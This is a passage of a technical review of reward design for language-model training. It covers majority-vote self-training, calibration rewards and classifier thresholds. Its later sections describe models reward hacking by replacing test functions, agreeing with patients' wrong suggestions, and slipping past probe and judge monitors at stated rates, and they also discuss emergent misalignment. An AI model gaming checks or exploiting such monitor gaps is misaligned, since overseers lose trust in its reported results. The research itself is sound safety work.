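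Vote training fixed some wrong majorities on problems the model never trained on. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 started with a wrong majority, and 13 of those ended with the right one. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. In a related experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded confident answers while training separately on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong, which supports the idea that learning spreads between problems.

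### Agreement without accuracy

The outlook is worse for the trained problems themselves. He and colleagues calculate what happens if each round of training goes all the way to its optimum. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the probability $p$ of the majority answer becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds, while the right one falls to 21%, 10% and 4%. Real updates shift the probabilities less than this, but He and colleagues prove that the process converges on the first majority answer, provided that this answer keeps its majority and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that the model converges on its most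 likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote wrong more often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a vote that is wrong because of an unlucky sample, which more samples do fix. If there are two possible answers and the model is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and a vote among 65 is wrong about 95% of the time.

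*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse at 21.6% of the problems after starting out able to solve them, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, but its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more reliable on others that it could already solve. Among the problems that ended badly, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse at only 0.8% of its MATH-500 problems.

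Wilson and colleagues saw more repairs than damage, which seems to contradict these figures, but they measured problems outside the training set, which wrong votes can affect only through the shared update. Test-time training returns to the same few problems many times (80 passes in Zuo and colleagues' AIME runs), so even a small effect from each wrong label can accumulate. A prompt's own gradient also counts for more in a small batch. With eight prompts, it accounted for 3% to 30% of the change in the model's output on that prompt.

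The gap between training on majority votes and training on true answers is clearest on hard problems. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 both ways. Its accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with votes and to 62.7% with true answers. With votes, the model's agreement with itself soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. On the easier MATH-500, the gap was much smaller (80.4% with votes, 90.8% with true answers). The gaps are partly due to memorisation, which training on a test's own answers rewards, but both methods had the same questions to learn from. Zuo and colleagues count lucky hits as a strength of vote training, but Yang and colleagues argue that they are a major reason it converges quickly and achieves less, because the model earns higher rewards by giving consistent answers, right or wrong.

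Longer training on larger datasets can fail completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,000 competition problems, using majority votes in place of true answers. Accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because all the responses to each question agree. But since they all make the same error, the errors no longer cancel out in the vote as they did early in training.

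He et al. tried many training settings, and nearly all of them eventually degraded. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In tests by Rahman et al., only Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved when trained on their own majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models.

Small test sets are safer in this respect. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME questions, the model soon gave the same answer nearly every time it saw a given question. All the responses in a group then got the same reward, so training stopped changing the model before it found the universal answer. But when training stops this way, any wrong majority answers also remain.

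### Softer votes, abstention and outside checks

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Developers can stop training when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set (1% of the data was enough), train only on the third of problems with the strongest majorities, or take all the labels from the model before training starts.

Fixed labels can teach the model less than fresh votes once training is under way. After 20 steps of vote training, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the original model's votes. These were right almost as often as fresh votes (33% against 35% of prompts) but delivered only 63% of the answer-key update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. However, fixed labels remove the incentive to agree for its own sake, because the model can no longer earn a high reward by giving one answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues found that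 fixed labels performed about as well as fresh votes overall and kept training stable.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting gives a correct minority answer the same zero reward as nonsense. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its share of the votes would keep more of the information that majority voting discards. In the example above, the wrong answer would get 0.40 and the right one 0.35, so training would still favor the wrong answer, but less strongly.

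But proportional rewards have a drawback on every other prompt, because they reward common wrong answers more than rare ones. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward that is proportional on average. They picked one response at random and rewarded every response that gave the same answer. This reward had a $c_\infty$ of 0.961, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. The majority vote gave the better update, despite being coarser, because its errors were specific to individual prompts.

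Soft weighting can instead reduce the influence of a whole prompt when its vote looks unreliable. Lin and colleagues lower the reward according to how often the prompt's majority answer has changed in recent steps. If the prompt is unstable, they also give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. They often skip prompts where a once-contested answer has become dominant. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% after ordinary vote training, a difference of only two or three problems.

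Wang and colleagues use the size of the majority to decide how cautiously to update the model. When votes are scattered, their method concentrates on comparisons that the model already ranks the same way as the vote. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. They acknowledge that it can't detect a confident mistake, because it treats a large majority as equally reliable whether the answer is right or wrong.

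The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) labels an answer as correct only when agreement among the model's answers passes a strict test. Otherwise, the model learns mainly from answers that the method can rule out. This avoids training on weak majorities, but on hard problems the model may have few answers to learn from.

Correcting a confident mistake requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before the vote decides the reward. Suppose ten of sixteen responses agree on a wrong answer and six on the right one. If a program that redoes the calculations confirms one of the ten and five of the six, a vote among confirmed responses picks the right answer by five to one. He et al. see more promise in such checks than in votes, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't change as the model trains.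 But these checks work only where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

### Hardening a student's own predictions

In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a weaker model. The stronger model, called the student, should learn the task without copying its supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, encouraged this with a confidence loss that hardens the student's own predictions:

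$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f_{\text{weak}}, f) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat f, f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises the student for giving the target a low probability. Together, the two terms are equivalent to training on a weighted average of $f_{\text{weak}}$ and $\hat f$. Suppose the supervisor's probability is 0.3, the student's is 0.8, and the threshold is below 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged target is 0.65, so the student can keep answering "yes", whereas training on the supervisor's probability alone would pull it towards "no".

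As with a model's majority vote, this helps if the student's initial answer is right and reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. Unlike the vote, it prevents the student from lowering the loss by giving every example the same answer, because Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch fell on each side.

A student trained on correct labels outperforms the weak supervisor, and they measured success as the share of that gap closed by weak-to-strong training. On language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in size between the two models was largest. None of their methods worked in every setting, and results for reward models remained far from closing the gap.

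*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to keep students from copying errors, by swapping the student's and supervisor's probabilities in the loss. With reverse cross-entropy, a 95% label pushes the student about seven times as hard as a 60% label, so labels the supervisor is unsure of matter less. The reversed losses beat the standard ones in most of the settings tested. Reverse cross-entropy also makes the student more confident, since it is lowest when the student is certain of the answer the supervisor prefers.

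Rahman and colleagues instead changed the training that came before reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B model did not improve with majority votes or with an answer key that was 70% wrong. They then took the base version of the same model, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved under both kinds of supervision. It did not learn from majority votes when it was fine-tuned on the same problems without the reasoning.

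## Does a pass-or-fail reward make a model overconfident?

With an answer key, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average if it guesses, which is better than the 0 it gets for saying "I don't know". Guessing is still better at a 1% chance, so to maximize its reward the model should never say "I don't know".

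The reward for a guess is also the same whether the model presents it as certain or uncertain, so training does not push the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

### Binary grading and hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They trace the first errors to pretraining, where a model learns to predict text and meets many facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers compare models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might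 rate it below an answer containing factual errors.

A follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column below shows the score per 100 questions with one point deducted for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
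|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

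which is positive only when $p > t$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

They tested how such rules would affect a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced errors in all four leading models tested, but also accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro). With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. But stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

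*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing and extends it to reward models that favour confident, wordy answers. But neither paper by Kalai and colleagues trains models under different grading rules, so neither measures how much hallucination the incentive causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which also shows that developers can teach restraint while most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

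### Scoring the stated confidence

A developer can ask the model for a probability and score it, instead of penalizing errors based on a single confidence threshold. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

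Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build this into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

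$$E[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward if 30% likely to be right | Expected reward if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
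| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Each outcome is still only right or wrong, but the model can learn a probability of 30% because it trains on many answers of the same kind. When 30% of those answers are right, no other single probability gets a better average score.

The reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$, and then gains $c - t$. This is their penalty rule with every score multiplied by $1-t$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that adding up these gains over all thresholds gives half the RLCR reward:

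$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2qc - q^2 = c-(q-c)^2$$

RLCR therefore trains the model for every threshold at once. It doesn't teach the model to abstain, because a guess that the model correctly rates as 10% likely to be right still gets a reward slightly above zero on average. The user decides which answers are too uncertain to use.

### Why the score must be bounded

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero. RLCR makes this unattractive because the reward for correctness always outweighs what the model could save on the Brier score. For a general scoring rule $S(q,c)$, where lower is better, and a reward of $\lambda$ for a correct answer, Damani and colleagues prove that honest reporting favours better answers if and only if

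$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

For the Brier score, the left-hand side is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The left-hand side is then $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ works. With $\lambda = 1$, an honest answer that is 30% likely to be right scores −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the honest one is less than about 65% likely to be right.

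Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but never right. The same thing happened on real questions when they removed the correctness term and trained on the Brier score alone. But the logarithmic version of RLCR didn't collapse on real questions. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, so a model with an incentive to sabotage its answers won't necessarily learn to do so.

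### What RLCR changed

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

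Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, sorted by stated confidence and weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the table, "classifier" means a second 7B model trained to predict whether the pass-or-fail model's answers are right. The last two columns are averages over tasks from other domains.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
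|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass or fail, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Pass or fail | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Pass or fail, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
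| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On its training tasks, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration error in other domains remained large, at 0.21 and 0.25.

According to the paper, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for domains outside training. On the training tasks, pass-or-fail rewards reduced calibration error, mainly because the models became more accurate. The HotpotQA model stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37, matching the table. In other domains, the HotpotQA model's accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. So pass-or-fail training mostly left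 existing overconfidence in place and sometimes made it worse.

RLCR also worked on those two models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, where the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 after pass-or-fail training. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the original pass-or-fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without this analysis reached 0.09.

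Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The calibration error was 0.31, which isn't surprising, because this reward only trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right exceeds 50%. The test also had to forbid abstaining so that every answer would have a confidence.

These results show that right-or-wrong outcomes contain enough information to teach a model calibrated probabilities. The pass-or-fail model and the RLCR model learned from the same outcomes, but only the RLCR reward depended on the model's stated confidence.

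Continuous rewards can also discourage a model from admitting doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it had this hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. Replacing a pass-or-fail reward with these models' scores would penalise expressions of doubt even when the doubt was justified.

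### Failures and rivals

Later work has found RLCR's benefits harder to obtain. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't rule out the method working on this model. A supervised method starting from the same checkpoint reached a calibration error of 0.031.

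*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible cause: reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model already produces. If the model never outputs 60%, training can't reinforce that value, even when it would earn a higher reward. The training signal is also weak among the values the model does produce. For an answer that is 75% likely to be right, a stated confidence of 90% instead of 95% raises the expected reward by less than 0.02. But at a stated 90%, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1.8, so chance differences in correctness can easily hide the benefit of lower confidence.

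*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reduces this noise by comparing each stated confidence with the success rate of the whole group of responses. Because every response to a question has the same target, the model learns how hard the question is for it, but not which of its answers are more likely to be correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead extends the RLCR reward to use confidence the model states during its reasoning.

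Even a well-calibrated model may not help a user who needs reliable answers. A model that is right 73% of the time and gives every answer 73% confidence has no calibration error, but a user who can tolerate only 5% errors can't tell which answers to accept. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) therefore measures the largest share of questions a user could accept, starting with the most confident answers, while keeping errors at or below 5%. On mathematics, that share was 0.8% for RLCR and 42.4% for the paper's own method, CARE, although both models were 73.1% accurate.

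CARE pools answers to many questions and, for each of several error limits, finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within that limit. It rewards correct answers with confidence above the thresholds and wrong answers with confidence below them. It also rewards varied confidence values, because models tend to repeat round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, which makes it hard to rank their best answers.

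RLCR's expected reward is highest when the model's confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that RLCR pushes confidence towards 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, but this is true only of single outcomes. With its thresholds fixed, CARE's threshold reward is highest at a confidence of 1 for any answer more likely right than wrong, so CARE relies on its rewards for variety to keep its confidence values spread out. Those values may be better for ranking answers, but "80%" may not mean an 80% chance of being right. CARE also learns entirely from right-or-wrong outcomes, so the coarseness of those outcomes can't explain RLCR's low score.

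### Rewards from a calibrated judge

Where there is no answer key, a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct can serve as the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a solution and gives a probability that its final answer is correct. They average this over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with

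$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(\hat p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\hat p) = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, which gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, so a raw probability of 50% becomes 36%.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, again without dividing by the standard deviation, and changed only the reward. The ordinary judge in the table is the language model that FuturixAI built its own judge from. It received the same adjustments, but its probabilities came from its next-word predictions.

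| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Judge's calibration error during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key without seeing any correct answers. It is less clear that calibration was the reason, because the calibrated judge's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge wasn't statistically significant and each reward had only one training run. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so better judgement had little chance to help.

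The judge was less reliable on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The model trained with the judge scored 74.1% and the one trained with the answer key scored 75.3%, which again was not a significant difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

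A calibrated judge isn't enough to make the trained model honest about its uncertainty. In this experiment, the judge's "incorrect" option included missing answers, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would earn about 0.3 on average from a well-calibrated judge, while "I don't know" would earn close to zero. To remove the advantage of confident guessing, the developer would also have to ask the trained model how confident it is and score that confidence.

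### When the outcomes are mislabeled

RLCR trains a model to estimate the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If the checker makes mistakes, this differs from the probability $p$ that the answer is right. When a share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes flip at random, the best stated confidence is $q = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$, as in the earlier calculation for randomly flipped rewards.

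The table shows the confidence that earns the most with three kinds of faulty checker.

| True chance of being right | 10% of outcomes flipped | 20% of right answers rejected | 20% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 24% | 44% |
| 60% | 58% | 48% | 68% |
| 95% | 86% | 76% | 96% |

Random flips pull the model's confidence towards 50%, while one-sided errors push it down or up. In all three cases, an answer that is more likely to be right still gets more reward on average, so the model should choose the same answers but state the wrong confidence. Majority labels also distort confidence, as when 70% agreement became 84% in the earlier example.

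Shared errors can also change which answer the model chooses. If a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model earns 1 by giving that answer with 100% confidence. An answer that is 80% likely to be right, given with 80% confidence, earns 0.64 on average. Scoring confidence then teaches the model to be certain of something false. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could make training unstable, so they used only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

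If the flips are random and the developer knows their rate, the true probability can be recovered:

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, the correction raises a stated confidence of 86% to 95%. Measuring the error rate requires some answers with trusted labels. A single correction can't repair a shared error, because the same stated confidence may be accurate for one kind of answer and badly wrong for another.

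## When should a safety classifier's score become accept or reject?

Even if a classifier's score is a calibrated probability of harm, developers who screen training data have to choose a threshold for rejecting samples, because each sample either goes into the training set or stays out. Developers who use a classifier as a monitor to flag reward hacking during reinforcement learning can either apply a threshold or lower the reward by an amount that depends on the score.

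### Screening 10,000 samples

Suppose 1% of 10,000 samples are bad. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 90% of the bad samples and 5% of the good ones, which is 90 of the 100 bad samples and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Discarding these 585 samples leaves 9,415, of which 10 are bad, so the bad share falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Only 15% of the discarded samples are bad, but discarding them may still be worthwhile. If losing a good sample costs $g$ and training on a bad one costs $h$, the developer should discard a sample whose probability of being bad is $p$ when $ph > (1-p)g$, which means

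$$p > \frac{g}{g+h}$$

If accepting a bad sample does 50 times as much damage as rejecting a good one, the threshold for rejection should be about a 2% probability that the sample is bad. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, which depend on how common bad samples are. If 20% of the samples were bad and the classifier's two error rates stayed the same, 82% of flagged samples and 2.6% of passed samples would be bad.

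A classifier's error rates can also change when it is used on a different kind of data. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on general examples of deception and sycophancy, and chose thresholds that wrongly flagged about 1%, 5% or 10% of the good samples in that kind of data. They then measured its error rates on programming answers, some of which involved cheating. The last two columns of the table apply those rates to the 10,000 samples above.

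| Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms | Bad samples caught | Good samples discarded | Bad share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 79 | 0.88% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 950 | 0.54% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 3,930 | 0.20% |

The probe ranks answers equally well in every row, since only the threshold differs. But a developer who expected to lose 10% of the good samples would lose 40%.

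Coarse scores also limit where a threshold can go. Wong and colleagues used language-model judges that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and wanted thresholds with at most 5% false alarms. For one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, no threshold met that limit on the programming answers, since even the strictest one wrongly flagged 11%.

### One score, three uses

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. The model could exploit a loophole by replacing the test function with its own version. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking, which Wong and colleagues defined as more hacks than correct answers.

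They compared three ways of using a monitor's score:

- Screening drops flagged responses from the update.
- A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from every flagged response, normally the 3 points for passing the tests.
- A proportional penalty subtracts more from responses with higher scores, with no threshold.

Suppose a group of four responses contains a correct answer, an honest failure and two hacks, one of which the monitor misses. The table shows their GRPO advantages with a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum penalty of 3.

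| Response | Monitor score | No monitor | Screening | Fixed penalty | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.2 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.00 | +1.24 |
| Honest failure | 0.1 | −1.73 | −1.41 | −1.00 | −1.24 |
| Hack, flagged | 0.9 | +0.58 | dropped | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| Hack, missed | 0.4 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.00 | +0.69 |

Both penalties make the flagged hack less likely, while screening only stops it from being reinforced. The missed hack gets the same reward as the correct answer under either screening or the fixed penalty. The proportional penalty lowers that reward, because it also penalizes the hack's score of 0.4.

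Whether a fixed penalty makes hacking unprofitable depends on three rates. Let $r$ be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. If the penalty is $w$ times the reward for passing the tests, and hacks always pass when nobody penalises them, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3wf$ on average and a hack earns $3.5 - 3wr$. Honest attempts earn more when

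$$w(r-f) > 1-s$$

Wong and colleagues put the success rate at about 35% when hacking starts to rise sharply, so the left-hand side has to exceed 0.65. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest attempts reaches 0.8 with a normal-sized penalty. The probe reaches only 0.12, 0.41 and 0.48 at its three thresholds. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% of hacks with 3.5% false alarms, which gives 0.64, just below the required 0.65. On a problem that the model never solves, the left-hand side has to exceed 1, which no imperfect monitor can achieve without a larger penalty.

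The experiments fit this calculation fairly well. With fixed penalties of normal size, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole. Small penalties and strict thresholds did nothing to stop the hacking, while larger penalties and looser thresholds suppressed it in more runs. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, only 60% of runs ended in hacking, even without a monitor.

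Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack, 4 of 10 runs still ended in reward hacking. Their definition of a hack covered only answers that replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Some answers replaced the function but also solved the problem, so they passed the screen and received the full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing the replacement of tests, and nothing discouraged it. A threshold that rejected more answers might have worked better than the perfect labels, because it would also have dropped many of these borderline ones.

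The proportional penalty had a different problem. With its maximum doubled, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model stopped trying to solve the tasks. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for almost every response, including honest failures. If every attempt at a task fails, most of the differences in reward come from the monitor's scores, and GRPO magnifies those differences. Training then favours the responses that the monitor rates least suspicious, which can include a trivial program that doesn't attempt the task.

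Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a medical chat task in which the model could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. At the original threshold, the probe caught 18% of such answers with 10% false alarms, and penalising the flagged answers didn't reduce the behaviour. They then lowered the threshold, switched from penalties to screening, and used easier questions. At the lower threshold, the probe caught 75% of such answers with 48% false alarms. Together, the three changes reduced the behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and lowered medical accuracy by only 1.2 points. That many false alarms would waste a lot of data in a fixed dataset, where discarded samples can't be replaced, but in reinforcement learning the model can write more responses, although each update then uses fewer of them.

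### When scores pile up at the cut-off

A threshold changes the verdict abruptly, which matters most when many scores are close to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports an extreme case. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. A judge rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

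Across 2,100 answers from misaligned models, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four-fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30. A score of 20 counted as misaligned and a score of 30 didn't, so the result depended almost entirely on which of the two scores the judge gave.

Small changes to the cutoff or the judge can change the misalignment rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 score 20, 45 score 30 and 15 score 60. If answers below 30 count as misaligned, the rate is 40%. If answers at exactly 30 also counted, it would be 85%. With the original cutoff, if the judge became slightly more lenient and scored ten of the 20-point answers at 30, the rate would fall from 40% to 30%, while the average score would rise only from 30.5 to 31.5.

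For this reason, Nadaf compared average alignment scores instead of misalignment rates in the main experiment. The threshold could detect large effects, such as an intervention that reduced the measured rate from 27.7% to zero and raised the average score by 59 points. But the threshold couldn't reliably detect smaller effects. Models trained on insecure code should have been more misaligned than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material, yet their measured rates were 1.8–5.2%, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the teaching-material models.

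A threshold can also make every answer fail because of a technical fault. Nadaf considered calculating each score from the judge's probabilities for the next piece of text, but found in a preliminary check that this judge writes numbers one digit at a time. The calculation would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8, and every answer would have failed the coherence test without an error message.

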